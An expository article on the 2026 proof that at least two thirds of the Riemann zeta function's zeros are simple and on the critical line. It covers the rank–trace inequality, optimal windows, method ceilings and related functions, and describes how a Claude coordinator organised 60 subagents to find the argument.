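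The calculation also assumed that products of waves from two different prime powers n and m cancel. Such a product contains a wave of frequency log(n/m), which cancels over the range from T to 2T if it goes through enough of its cycle there. The slowest waves come from prime powers that are close together. For neighbouring whole numbers near T/2π, the frequency is about 2π/T, so the wave completes about one cycle over the range. An inequality that Montgomery and Vaughan published in 1974 makes this precise by bounding the combined effect of all these products on ‖G‖² by a constant times T. This is negligible compared with N for large T, because N grows like T log T.

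A longer window would include larger prime powers, whose products need not cancel. A shorter one gives a weaker theorem. If the window's length is λL for some λ below 1, there are only about λN copies, and Alpöge and Furman find that the proportion of simple zeros on the line is at least

2 − 1/λ − λ/3

This is 2/3 at λ = 1. It falls to 0.589 at λ = 0.9, where the prime powers go up to about T^0.9, and to 0 at λ = 0.55.

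These estimates are much simpler than the ones used for the earlier records. The proof uses no mollifier and no Kloosterman sums. Apart from the explicit formula and the inequality of Montgomery and Vaughan, it relies only on standard facts about the number of zeros and the average density of the primes.

### A first bound: one half

The two totals already give a proportion. Since tr G = N, the positive eigenvalues add up to at least N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of their sum is at most their number multiplied by the sum of their squares. Hence

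number of positive eigenvalues ≥ N² / (4/3 × N) = 3/4 × N

Now let s be the number of simple zeros on the line. Let b be the number of multiple zeros on the line, counting each location once, plus the number of off-line pairs. Each simple zero on the line supplies one positive square, and so does each of the b other items. G therefore has at most s + b positive eigenvalues. But each of the b items also accounts for at least two of the N zeros, so

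s + 2b ≤ N

So b is at most (N − s)/2, and s + b is at most (N + s)/2. If (N + s)/2 is at least 3N/4, then s is at least N/2.

So at least half of the zeros are simple and on the line, well above the previous record of 40.75%. One of Claude's subagents found this argument on the night of 3 August, according to the transcript in Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*. Another subagent improved the result to two thirds the next day.

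An example with 12 zeros shows what the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality misses. Suppose all 12 lie on the line, where 8 are simple and the other 4 form two double zeros. If their contributions don't overlap, G has eight eigenvalues equal to 1, two equal to 2 and two equal to 0. Its trace is 8 + 4 = 12, and the squares of its eigenvalues add up to 8 + 8 = 16, which is 4/3 × 12. The proof works with exactly these totals.

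Cauchy–Schwarz gives at least 144/16 = 9 positive eigenvalues, and so at least 2 × 9 − 12 = 6 simple zeros on the line. The true numbers are 10 and 8. The inequality allows for a matrix with nine eigenvalues of 4/3, which might come from six simple zeros and three off-line pairs. But a simple zero on its own has an eigenvalue of 1, and an off-line pair has a positive eigenvalue of at least 2. Without overlap, the six simple zeros and three pairs would have a sum of squares of at least 6 + 12 = 18, which is more than 16. To rule out this case even with overlap, the proof needs an inequality that treats simple zeros and off-line pairs differently.

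### The rank–trace inequality

Split G into two parts, P and Q. P contains the contributions of the simple zeros on the line, and Q contains everything else. P has no negative eigenvalues and its rank is at most s, while Q has at most b positive eigenvalues. The rank–trace inequality states that

rank P ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖²

It holds for any two symmetric matrices with these properties, whether or not they have anything to do with zeros.

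The proof is short if P and Q don't overlap. For any real number x, the square (x − 1)² is at least 0, so x² ≥ 2x − 1. Applying this to each nonzero eigenvalue of P and adding up gives

‖P‖² ≥ 2 tr P − rank P

Similarly, (y − 2)² is at least 0, so y² ≥ 4y − 4. Apply this to each positive eigenvalue of Q. For a negative eigenvalue, y² is positive and 4y is negative, so y² ≥ 4y without the −4. There are at most b positive eigenvalues, and hence

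‖Q‖² ≥ 4 tr Q − 4b

If P and Q do not overlap, ‖P + Q‖² equals ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖². Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives the result. Equality holds when the nonzero eigenvalues of P are all 1 and Q has exactly b nonzero eigenvalues, all 2, as in the example with 12 zeros. Montgomery's argument uses the same inequality, x² ≥ 2x − 1, with multiplicities in place of eigenvalues.

When P and Q overlap, there is an additional term:

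‖P + Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖² + 2 tr(PQ)

Q is the difference Q₊ − Q₋, where Q₊ contains its positive eigenvalues and Q₋ contains its negative ones with the sign removed. The overlap of P with Q₊ only increases the sum of squares, so it is harmless. The overlap with Q₋ enters with a minus sign, because a negative direction from an off-line pair can cancel part of a simple zero's contribution. This is a new form of the difficulty caused by Montgomery's negative terms.

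A trace inequality due to John von Neumann limits the cancellation. Let p₁, p₂, … be the eigenvalues of P and n₁, n₂, … those of Q₋, both in decreasing order. Von Neumann's inequality states that

tr(PQ₋) ≤ p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + p₃n₃ + …

In other words, the overlap is greatest when the largest eigenvalues line up with each other. It follows that

‖P‖² + ‖Q₋‖² − 2 tr(PQ₋) ≥ (p₁ − n₁)² + (p₂ − n₂)² + …

Applying x² ≥ 2x − 1 again, with x = p − n, shows that each term with p ≠ 0 is at least 2p − 2n − 1. The rank–trace inequality requires only 2p − 4n − 1, because it contains 4 tr Q, which each negative eigenvalue −n lowers by 4n. The cancellation therefore lowers the bound by 2n, half of the 4n that the inequality allows. When p = 0, the term is n², which is at least −4n. Adding the contribution of Q₊, which is the same as before, completes the proof.

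Cancellation doesn't help to make G small, because the trace of an off-line pair is always 2, so a negative eigenvalue comes with a larger positive one. For example, suppose there is one simple zero on the line, with eigenvalue 1, and one off-line pair, with eigenvalues 3 and −1. If the −1 exactly cancels the 1, only the 3 is left, and the sum of squares is 9. If the pair were instead very close to the line, with no overlap, the eigenvalues would be 1 and 2, and the sum of squares would be only 5.

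In its announcement, Anthropic credits the result to this part of the argument, citing Claude's "courage to treat the entire space", with positive and negative directions together and without requiring the quadratic form to be diagonal.

### Putting the pieces together

The rest is substitution. The rank of P is at most s, the trace of Q is N − tr P, and ‖P + Q‖² is R × N, where R is 4/3 for the flat window. The rank–trace inequality becomes

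s ≥ 4N − 2(tr P + 2b) − R × N

Each simple zero on the line contributes at most 1 to the trace of P, so tr P is at most s. Since s + 2b is at most N, the bracket is at most N too. This leaves

s ≥ 4N − 2N − R × N = (2 − R) × N

With R = 4/3, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and on the critical line. This answers the question Goldston and Suriajaya asked about Montgomery's proof.

For the 12 zeros in the example, the bound is 48 − 24 − 16 = 8, which is the exact number of simple zeros.

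If all 12 zeros were off the line, in six pairs, then s would be 0 and the inequality would require 0 ≥ 48 − 24 − ‖G‖², so the sum of squares would have to be at least 24. The eigenvalues of G give the same bound directly. At most six would be positive, and those would add up to at least 12, so their average would be at least 2 and the sum of their squares at least 6 × 4 = 24. But the primes give a sum of squares of 16, so this arrangement is impossible.

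The table shows the intermediate cases. Replacing two simple zeros on the line with a pair off the line raises the smallest possible sum of squares by 2.

| Simple zeros on the line | Off-line pairs | Smallest possible sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 0 | 6 | 24 |

A sum of 16 is compatible with the first two rows and rules out the last two. The first row remains possible because simple zeros on the line can also have a sum of squares above 12. When two of them are very close together, they have nearly the same list of v's, so their eigenvalues are close to 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1. The squares of these eigenvalues then add up to nearly 4, as for a double zero or an off-line pair near the line.

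The bound is weaker than two thirds at heights a computer can reach. Claude calculated it for the range from 1,000 to 2,000, which contains about 868 zeros. There the sum of squares is 1.387 times the trace instead of 1.333, which by itself lowers the proportion from 66.7% to 61.3%. The proof must also allow for about 54 zeros just outside the range, which lowers the proportion further to 49%. All of these zeros were already known to be on the line, so the calculation only illustrates how the bound behaves.

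### Why the simple zeros go in P alone

In the first draft, Claude put every zero on the line into P, including multiple zeros. The rank of P then counts the distinct zeros on the line, and the same steps show that there are at least 2/3 × N of them. But some of those could be double zeros, so for simple zeros the draft still had only the one half from Cauchy–Schwarz.

Moving the multiple zeros to Q removes this weakness, and the rank of P then counts only simple zeros. A multiple zero on the line, like an off-line pair, adds one positive direction and accounts for at least two of the N zeros, so the inequality s + 2b ≤ N still holds.

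### Five sixths of the zeros are distinct

The new split also improves the bound on distinct zeros, which was 3/4 in the first draft. Go back to the inequality

s ≥ 4N − 2(tr P + 2b) − R × N

and this time use only the fact that tr P is at most s. Rearranging gives

3s + 4b ≥ (4 − R) × N

Subtracting s + 2b ≤ N from this leaves

2(s + b) ≥ (3 − R) × N

The sum s + b counts each location on the line once and each off-line pair once. An off-line pair has two locations, so the number of distinct zeros is at least s + b. It is therefore at least (3 − R)/2 × N, which is 5/6 × N when R = 4/3.

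In the example with two double zeros, this gives 10 distinct zeros out of 12, which is exactly right. If two off-line pairs replaced the double zeros, all 12 zeros would be distinct, but the bound would still be 10.

### From 66.7% to 67.25%

The only thing left to adjust is the window. Let ψ be the square of the window, rescaled to an interval from −1/2 to 1/2. Alpöge and Furman give the constant R for a general window as

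R(ψ) = ( ∫ψ(u)² du + ∫∫ |u − v| ψ(u)ψ(v) du dv ) / ( ∫ψ(u) du )²

The term with ψ² comes from the average density of the zeros, and the term with |u − v| comes from the primes. For the flat window, ψ is 1 everywhere, so the density term is 1 and the prime term is the average distance between two random points on an interval of length 1, which is 1/3.

A smaller R gives a better theorem, but the two terms pull in opposite directions. The density term is smallest when ψ is flat. The prime term becomes smaller when more of ψ is near the centre, because the distances |u − v| are then shorter. At the best compromise, the quantity

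ψ(u) + ∫ |u − v| ψ(v) dv

has the same value at every u. Differentiating twice turns this condition into ψ″ + 2ψ = 0. The symmetric solution is

ψ(u) = cos(√2 × u)

which falls from 1 at the centre to 0.76 at the two ends. This raises the density term from 1 to 1.0061 and lowers the prime term from 0.3333 to 0.3214. Together they make

R = 1/2 + (1/√2) × cot(1/√2) = 1.3275

The proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line is therefore at least 2 − R = 0.6725, and the proportion of distinct zeros is at least (3 − R)/2 = 0.8362. Carneiro, Chandee, Littmann and Milinovich proved in 2017 that no other window gives a smaller R. In the Cauchy–Schwarz version of the argument, the cosine window would have raised the bound only from 0.5 to 0.5066.

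The proof hardly changes for the Dirichlet L-functions. Their zeros off the line also come in pairs, so the argument about positive and negative directions is the same. On the prime side, the explicit formula multiplies each Λ(n) by a complex number of absolute value 1, or by 0 if n shares a factor with a fixed whole number q. Only the squares of the absolute values enter ‖G‖², so all but finitely many primes contribute the same amount as before. R and the proportions are therefore the same for each window.

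## What did the theorem leave out, and how far can its method go?

The August proof left a third of the zeros unaccounted for. Sharper estimates would not have helped, because the trace of G and the sum of its squared entries have the same values whether all the zeros are simple and on the line or exactly two thirds are.

The example with 12 zeros shows why. Its zeros lie on the critical line at whole multiples of the average gap, with eight simple zeros in consecutive places, then two double zeros, each followed by an empty place. With the flat window, the contributions of different places do not overlap, so the trace is 12 and the sum of squares is 16, in the ratio that the primes require. If the two zeros at each double zero move a tiny distance apart along the line, all 12 zeros are simple and on it. If they move apart sideways instead, they become an off-line pair. The matrix hardly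 changes in either case.

| The last four zeros | Simple zeros on the line | Distinct zeros | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two double zeros | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Two very close pairs on the line | 12 | 12 | about 16 |
| Two off-line pairs very near the line | 8 | 12 | about 16 |

"Nothing in the method distinguishes between 'two thirds' and 'all'", Alpöge and Furman write.

A different window can rule out this particular arrangement. With the cosine window, the primes require a sum of squares of 1.3275 per zero, but the eight simple and two double zeros alone give 16/12, or 1.3333. No single window gives a better bound than the cosine, but combining the information from many windows might.

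### The ceiling at 68.2%

The unconditional version of Montgomery's theorem gives the weighted total over pairs of zeros for every weight that involves only values of α up to 1, and so only prime powers up to about T. Alpöge and Furman call a lower bound that relies on this information a bandwidth-one certificate, after the limit on α. The certificate is a formula that computes a number from the pair totals, and for any arrangement of zeros that number must not exceed the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line. The August bound is a certificate of this kind.

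After Claude's session, Eric Easley found a ceiling for all such certificates, and Stephen McAleer sharpened it. The ceiling comes from a weighted mix of hypothetical arrangements of zeros, all on the critical line. Each arrangement repeats after 256 average gaps and has 256 zeros in each repeat, some simple and some double. The weights make the average pair totals match those of the zeta function at α = 1/256, 2/256, …, 255/256 to about 40 decimal places, yet on average only 68.18% of the zeros in the mix are simple.

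In each of these arrangements, a certificate can't exceed the proportion of simple zeros, so its average over the mix is at most 68.18%. The certificate depends only on the pair totals, and the mix has the same average totals as the zeta function. It therefore can't prove more than 68.18% for the zeta function, apart from a small allowance for the values of α in between. In the first version of the paper, Claude put the ceiling at 68.185%.

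The data for this mix are not public, so Knausgård computed another from the description and checked it with two separate programs. The new mix has slightly fewer simple zeros, 0.6818276 of the total instead of 0.6818287, so the original was not quite the best possible. The ceiling is still 0.68185 for simple zeros on the line, and Knausgård obtains 0.84093 for distinct zeros. Both figures assume a mild smoothness condition on the window, which the windows in use satisfy. Knausgård does not know whether arrangements with triple zeros would lower these figures.

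The August bounds of 67.25% and 83.62% were thus already close to the limits of their method, and later papers have closed part of the remaining gap. The November proof settles how many zeros are on the line but not how many are simple, so the ceiling still matters for simple zeros. The ceiling applies only to arguments from pair totals within this range. The bound of 19/27 (70.4%), which the November proof made unconditional, comes from a different method and is already higher.

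### Why the next step needs pairs of primes

Raising the ceiling requires pair totals for α above 1, and therefore prime powers larger than T. In the first version of the paper that Alpöge and Furman later rewrote, Claude estimated how far α would have to go:

| Proportion simple and on the line | α up to about | Prime powers up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.04 | T^1.04 |
| 80% | 1.26 | T^1.26 |
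| 90% | 1.70 | T^1.70 |

The difficulty is that products of waves from different prime powers no longer cancel. Suppose T is 10¹², so T^1.26 is about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. The product of the waves for two neighbouring whole numbers of that size contains a wave that completes only about one ten-thousandth of a cycle between T and 2T. This wave is almost constant, so it cannot average out. Even for numbers a few thousand apart, the wave does not complete a full cycle.

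The sum of squares then depends on how many such pairs there are. Calculating it requires knowing how often two primes of this size differ by 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to several thousand. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured formulas for these frequencies, but no one had proved them by August 2026. The Riemann hypothesis can't replace such a proof. Montgomery assumed it in 1973 and still had to stop at α = 1.

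### Cubes, fourth powers and beyond

Another way to get a stronger bound from G would be to use higher powers of its eigenvalues. The first bound, one half, used only the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. Those two sums imply that at least 3/4 of the eigenvalues are positive, which gives a proportion of 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2.

Alpöge and Furman work out what the same argument would give with fourth powers. They assume that the eigenvalues of G follow the distribution that random matrix theory predicts. The averages of the eigenvalues and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers would then be 1, 4/3, 2 and 13/4. With these averages, at most 5/36 of the eigenvalues can be zero or negative. That leaves at least 31/36 positive, and the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line is at least

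2 × 31/36 − 1 = 13/18

or 72.2%. This is above the ceiling of 68.2% because fourth powers contain information about groups of four zeros as well as pairs. If the averages of all higher powers also had their predicted values, the proportion would be 100%, which would still fall short of the Riemann hypothesis.

The fourth-power average is a hypothesis because it involves four prime powers at once. Calculating it requires knowing how often two numbers at a given distance, up to about T, are both products of two prime powers, which is a harder version of the problem with pairs of primes. Knausgård mentions a later report that claims 79.62% from powers up to the sixth, but its analytic part is not yet verified.

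Cubes are easier to handle, and Alpöge and Furman note that the sum of the cubes is known under the Riemann hypothesis. They combine it with the 19/27 bound to show that at least 85.08% of the zeros are distinct. The best earlier bound under the hypothesis was 84.77%. Neither figure has depended on an unproved assumption since November.

### Functions that resemble zeta but have zeros off the line

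In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied functions that share many properties of ζ but violate the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The Davenport–Heilbronn function is

f(s) = 1 + κ/2ˢ − κ/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + 0/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ + κ/7ˢ − …

where κ is about 0.284 and the numerators 1, κ, −κ, −1, 0 repeat for ever. It has a functional equation linking f(s) to f(1 − s), so its zeros off the critical line also come in pairs. But there are infinitely many of them. *Regular Arithmetic Functions, Volume I. Theory, Applications, Examples* (2026) gives a count for one range of heights: of 2,147 zeros, 176 are off the line, or about one in twelve.

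The function f has no Euler product. If it had one, the numerator at 6 would be the product of the numerators at 2 and 3, which is −κ², or about −0.08, but the numerator at 6 is 1.

The Epstein zeta function of a quadratic form such as x² + 5y² is the sum of 1/(x² + 5y²)ˢ over all pairs of whole numbers x and y except x = y = 0. This form takes the value 6, because 1 + 5 = 6, but never 2 or 3, so again the term at 6 cannot come from a product over primes. The class number counts the essentially different forms with the same discriminant, and for x² + 5y² it is 2. For x² + y² it is 1, and the Epstein function is 4 times the product of ζ and a Dirichlet L-function, both of which have Euler products. Davenport and Heilbronn proved that when the class number is greater than 1, the Epstein function has infinitely many zeros with real part above 1, where ζ has none.

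These functions are useful for testing proposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. If every step of a proof also works for f, then the proof would show that all the zeros of f are on the critical line, which is false, so the proof contains an error. A correct proof must use some property that f doesn't have. Claude's subagents had instructions to run such tests. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* reports their conclusion that they had a counterexample for every set of assumptions except the full one: the functional equation, an Euler product at every prime, and the Ramanujan bounds, which limit the size of the coefficients.

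The test is weaker for theorems about proportions. The function f is a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions, and Montgomery conjectured that 100% of the zeros of such combinations are on the line. Lamzouri proved that at least 31% are for combinations like f, in *Isolated zeros of the Riemann zeta function and zeros of linear combinations* (2026). So a method that gave two thirds for f would not necessarily be wrong.

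### Does the August proof work for these functions?

Alpöge and Furman seem to give conflicting answers about whether the method extends to other zeta functions. They write in their introduction that the inputs of the proof "hold for Davenport-Heilbronn and Epstein zeta functions". But they report in an appendix that Claude's reviewers tried the argument on these functions and got bounds that were too low, because the coefficients "grow too fast for the mean-value step".

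In the explicit formula for f, the coefficients of the series for −f′/f replace Λ(n). For ζ, the Euler product ensures that Λ(n) is 0 unless n is a prime power, and Λ(n) is never larger than log n. At n = 6, where Λ is 0, the coefficient for f is about 1.94. The more serious problem is at large n. Like the Epstein functions, f has zeros with real part above 1, and the series for f′/f cannot converge absolutely at such a zero, so some coefficients must be as large as a fixed power of n. The sum of their squares, which for ζ contributes N/3 to ‖G‖², can then exceed any multiple of N. Once ‖G‖² is more than 2N, the bound (2 − R) × N is negative and therefore useless.

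The two statements are compatible if "inputs" means only the general tools. The functional equation, a form of the explicit formula, and the inequality of Montgomery and Vaughan are all available for f, and the inequality holds for any coefficients. The first version of the paper lists such tools. But Alpöge and Furman's list of arithmetic inputs also includes estimates for sums of Λ(n)², which have no counterpart for f. If "inputs" includes those estimates, the sentence in the introduction is wrong. Either way, the August proof does not show that two thirds of the Davenport–Heilbronn function's zeros lie on the critical line.

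These functions therefore don't explain why the proof could not reach the Riemann hypothesis. The obstacle was its reliance on averages.

### Where else the method works

The August proof gives the same proportions for any single primitive Dirichlet L-function as for ζ. Alpöge and Furman obtain higher proportions in two other settings.

The method also applies to ξ′, the derivative of the completed zeta function ξ. The function ξ is ζ multiplied by factors that remove its trivial zeros and make ξ(s) equal to ξ(1 − s), so the zeros of ξ are exactly the nontrivial zeros of ζ. The zeros of ξ′ are different points, but they have the same symmetry about the critical line. With the flat window, the method shows that at least 85.8% of them are simple and on the line, and at least 92.9% are distinct. A better window raises these lower bounds to 86.9% and 93.4%.

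The proportions are higher because the zeros of ξ′ tend to be more evenly spaced than those of ξ, with fewer close pairs. In the formula 2 − R, R falls from 1.333 to 1.142.

In 1989, Conrey proved unconditionally that at least 79.9% of the zeros of ξ′ are simple and lie on the critical line. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Farmer, Gonek and Lee raised the bound to 85.8% in 2014, and Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat later raised it to 88.25%. The November proof gives 88.25% without that assumption, which improves on the August bound.

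The other setting is a family of Dirichlet L-functions. Each has a modulus q, which determines the classes of primes it describes. Alpöge and Furman average over the primitive ones with q up to a limit Q, giving less weight to those near the limit. Different L-functions multiply the same prime power by different complex numbers, so products of waves that would not cancel for a single function can cancel across the family. This extends the usable range of α from 1 to 3/2. On average, at least 81.1% of the zeros are then simple and on the line, and at least 90.5% are distinct.

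An average of 81.1% doesn't guarantee that proportion for any particular L-function. Alpöge and Furman omit the details of the calculation. The Lean proof covers the bounds for ξ′ but not this calculation.

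## How were the sixty agents organised?

In early August 2026, one instance of Claude, the coordinator, spent about two days assigning approaches to the Riemann hypothesis to other instances, called subagents. It launched 60 subagents, each with a written brief, and used their reports to decide what to try next. Thirty of them worked on approaches to the hypothesis that failed, and two produced the main ideas of the August proof. An earlier session, in late July, had gone through about 650 ideas without producing even part of a proof.

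### Claude Code and its subagents

Both sessions ran in Claude Code, a software-development tool in which Claude can run commands on a computer, read and write files, and start subagents. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, typed the requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, each subagent has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A subagent does its reading and calculating there and returns only a summary, so the coordinator can direct dozens of long investigations without filling its own window. Subagents normally run in the background, so the coordinator can start several and keep working.

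The coordinator starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent. Anthropic published the record of one such call, made at 21:29 UTC on 3 August, which launched the subagent that later found the argument for one half. The coordinator filled in a one-line description, a name, a type and a prompt of 6,135 characters. It referred to this subagent as E2. The type was "general-purpose", which is the default according to Anthropic's guide for developers.

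A subagent of this type doesn't see the conversation that led to its launch, so its prompt has to contain everything it needs. E2's prompt opened with "Research mathematician, maximal effort". It gave E2 a working directory and named three earlier subagents whose reports E2 should read first. It then described an idea to develop and listed the relevant theorems, with a question mark where the coordinator was unsure who had proved something. E2 had four tasks, the last of which was to look for a particular flaw that would make the idea worthless. It had to put all its reasoning into files and finish with a verdict of viable, empty or partial, in at most 300 words. The coordinator added that hostile referees would follow if E2 claimed a theorem.

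Other briefs from the same evening were 3,737 and 26,052 characters long. Most briefs also included the coordinator's own forecast of the result.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, describes the subagents as unable to see one another. But E2's transcript shows that, just after its brief, it received an automatic list of 30 other subagents it could message. It contacted none of them and knew of their work only from files on the machine they shared.

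The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself and never used the internet. When a subagent finished, the coordinator usually read only its final message, told Sumner the result and decided what to launch next. Several subagents stopped because of a fault or a limit on their output, and the coordinator restarted them by sending them messages.

### Which version of Claude was it?

Neither Alpöge and Furman nor Anthropic has named the model. Anthropic updated its announcement on 13 August, and in a copy from 20 November Anthropic still calls the model only an "unreleased research version". The published transcript of E2 leaves out the field that identifies the model.

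An unconfirmed rumour in August held that the model was Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents it as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. The dates fit the rumour, but they would fit any other model Anthropic was testing internally that summer equally well.

The subagents probably all ran on the same model as the coordinator. This is the default for general-purpose subagents in Claude Code, and the record of E2's launch contains no request for a different model.

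### The July session

Sumner began the first session by asking Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and he let it choose which mathematics to use. During the session Claude ran about a thousand short-lived agents in a fixed sequence, with some proposing ideas and others trying to refute them. Anthropic reports 650 ideas.

Of these, 106 survived the review, which meant only that nobody had found a contradiction in them. Each had a short note on what it established, and none was a partial proof. Claude saved the notes in a file on the machine, and that file was the main thing carried over to the second session.

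### Confidence is not evidence

About ten days later, Sumner opened a new conversation on the same machine. He told Claude to resume its work on the hypothesis and to "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities". This instance had no memory of the July session, so it began by reading the notes on the 106 survivors.

It sorted them into four groups. Some restated known theorems. Others were equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so proving them would be no easier than proving the hypothesis. A third group were numerical checks that agreed with the hypothesis over a finite range and proved nothing beyond it. The rest were close to tautologies.

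Claude replied that no amount of confidence would turn these fragments into a proof. It said it would not report the hypothesis as solved unless it had a proof that survived the same adversarial review that the July ideas went through.

Sumner pressed Claude again, telling it to believe in itself. Claude then agreed to work at full strength, on the understanding that it would keep the reviewers and report honestly whatever was left, even if that was nothing. It kept the list of 106 ideas and gave it to subagents so that they would not repeat them. According to the account from the logs, neither of the two arguments behind the August proof derives from anything the July session produced.

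### What were the subagents told to do?

Alpöge and Furman list three standing instructions that went to every subagent along with its line of attack:

- Write out an actual chain of reasoning, and don't merely claim that one exists.
- Test any proposed mechanism on objects for which the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis is false.
- Name the first step that is not fully justified.

The test objects included the Davenport–Heilbronn function and Epstein zeta functions, which have a functional equation but no Euler product. They also included Beurling systems, which replace the primes with some other sequence of numbers greater than 1, and the whole numbers with all the products of these new "primes". The resulting zeta function has an Euler product but generally no functional equation, and a suitable choice of "primes" can give it zeros off the line.

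On the evening of 3 August the coordinator sketched a Beurling system that stays very close to the ordinary whole numbers. Choose a height γ and a real part β between 1/2 and 1. Then go through the primes and delete each prime p at random, with probability

2 × p^(β−1) × (1 + cos(γ log p))

For β = 0.7 and a prime near a million, this lies between 0 and about 6%, depending on the cosine. The remaining system consists of the whole numbers with no deleted prime factor. By the coordinator's calculation, its zeta function has a zero off the line at β + iγ, another at the mirror image of that point, and a double zero at β. A method that used only the Euler product and the rough density of the whole numbers would also apply to this system, so it would fail the test.

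The coordinator thought the construction looked slightly too easy, so it used the 26,052-character brief to ask a subagent to verify or break it. The work settled the intended question about Beurling systems, but the result was essentially a known theorem.

The instruction to name the first unjustified step is useful because long arguments about the Riemann hypothesis often assume something equivalent to it, and a coordinator that reads only a summary can easily miss this.

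Not every brief contained all three instructions. E2's brief, which Anthropic published in full, has only the first, as a rule that all reasoning must go into files. It includes neither the test functions nor the request for the first unjustified step. Instead, it has a warning that cutting off the primes at a finite point might make zeros on the line look like zeros off it. According to the account from the logs, "nearly every" research brief included test cases, which is a more cautious claim than Alpöge and Furman's. They advise readers to trust the companion documents where these differ from their own account.

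### From known programmes to new directions

In the first half hour, the coordinator launched 13 subagents. It assigned three of them to the best-known programmes for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but an interruption from Sumner cancelled two of these after two minutes, before they had run. The third worked on a heat flow studied by Nicolaas de Bruijn and Charles Newman, which moves the zeros of a function closely related to ζ as time passes. At late enough times the zeros are all on the line, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to their already being there at time 0. The subagent examined what happens when the flow runs backwards and reported that this approach could not work.

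Another three had to invent something new. One of them looked for a whole-number version of the Hodge index theorem, a result in geometry that can be used to prove the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The remaining seven explored more distant areas, and Sumner had suggested the starting points for three of them. One of his suggestions was to ask how a single zero off the line would constrain the others. The subagent that tried this only reproduced known results.

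A few hours later, five more subagents measured how far existing methods could go. One tried to improve the Vinogradov–Korobov bounds, which control sums of waves and give the widest known region without zeros. These bounds lose a logarithmic factor, and the subagent failed to recover it.

All these attempts reached a dead end, a limit on what the method could achieve, or a statement at least as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. Sumner thought it was a sign of momentum that they were all running into the same obstacle. The coordinator corrected him, saying that the agents had only rediscovered what experts already knew.

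Sumner then asked which steps would bring a proof closer. The coordinator answered with a ladder of six rungs, and he told it to try them all at once:

| Rung | Task | What the coordinator expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A program that tests ideas against cases where the hypothesis fails | a usable tool or theorem |
| 1 | Better limits on the number of zeros far from the line | a usable tool or theorem |
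| 2 | An open question about Beurling systems | a usable tool or theorem |
| 3 | A positive quadratic form away from the critical line | a real chance |
| 4 | A geometric object that would make Weil's form positive | a moonshot |
| 5 | The Riemann hypothesis | a moonshot |

The program on rung 0 ruled out all 106 survivors of the July session. On rung 1, a subagent found that the software used to compute a published table had left out a lemma from 1979. Adding the lemma improved the table slightly in three narrow ranges.

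By the evening of 3 August, about 21 hours into the session, almost every result was negative. Sumner asked for more ideas, and the coordinator proposed seven, saying that they came from what its subagents had found that day. It launched subagents for four of them, including E2. After E2 reported its claim about half of the zeros, the coordinator launched many of the later subagents to check, extend or write up that claim.

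### Who did what?

Anthropic's announcement divides the 60 subagents into five groups. The account from the logs lists the subagents by name, so readers can see what each group contains.

| Role in the announcement | Number | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the key ideas | 2 | One found the argument for one half, the other the rank–trace inequality |
| Contributed ideas | 13 | 6 did work useful to the paper, 7 produced other results |
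| Tried to develop new ideas but failed | 30 | Attacks on the hypothesis, 2 of which never ran |
| Checked arguments | 13 | 8 reviewed the work behind the August proof, 5 reviewed other claims |
| Helped to write the paper | 2 | 1 wrote the drafts, 1 searched the literature |

Most of the subagents started out attempting the Riemann hypothesis. Claude sorted them afterwards by the purpose their work ended up serving.

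The announcement credits 13 contributors with giving ideas to the two key subagents, which overstates their role. Only three of them wrote reports that E2 read before it started, and two of those reports gave background but no step of the proof. Three others worked on E2's result after it came in, calculating the best window, extending the argument to Dirichlet L-functions, and studying higher powers of the eigenvalues.

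The other seven had little to do with the August theorem. Two developed the test cases and the program that applied them, and one corrected the table. The remaining four launches concerned Weil's form and led to a computer-assisted proof that the form is positive for test functions narrow enough to involve only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. Nobody refereed that proof during the session. The November proof has since superseded both this result and the corrections to the table.

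The total of 60 includes two subagents that never ran, and it counts one assignment twice because the coordinator relaunched it after a fault. It leaves out four agents that subagents started themselves, three to search the literature and one to act as a referee. It also leaves out seven that worked on a follow-up question after the paper was drafted.

### Do the published figures agree?

The announcement, Appendix B of Alpöge and Furman's paper, and the account from the logs describe the scale of the work somewhat differently.

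| | Announcement | Appendix B | Account from the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July session | 650 ideas | over 600 ideas, 106 survivors | about 1,000 agents, 106 survivors |
| Subagents | about 60, in August | about 60, in both sessions | 60 launched in August |
| Length of August session | a day and a half | three calendar days | 54 hours |
| Shell commands | 2,400, in August | several thousand, with numerical checks, in both sessions | no total |
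| Papers downloaded | 54 | 54, in both sessions | no total |
| Output tokens | 31 million, in both sessions | about 31 million, in both sessions | no total |

The sources conflict most clearly over the subagents. Alpöge and Furman count 60 across both sessions, but the logs show 60 launches in August alone and about a thousand agents in July, so the announcement is correct.

The three lengths given for the August session are consistent. The conversation lasted 54 hours and ran over three calendar days, and the final draft of the paper was ready after about 38 hours, or roughly a day and a half.

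A shell command is an instruction typed to the computer, for example to run a program. The 2,400 commands average about 41 for each of the 58 subagents that ran. E2's transcript contains 48, so its run was fairly typical in this respect. The model generated 31 million tokens, each a word or part of a word.

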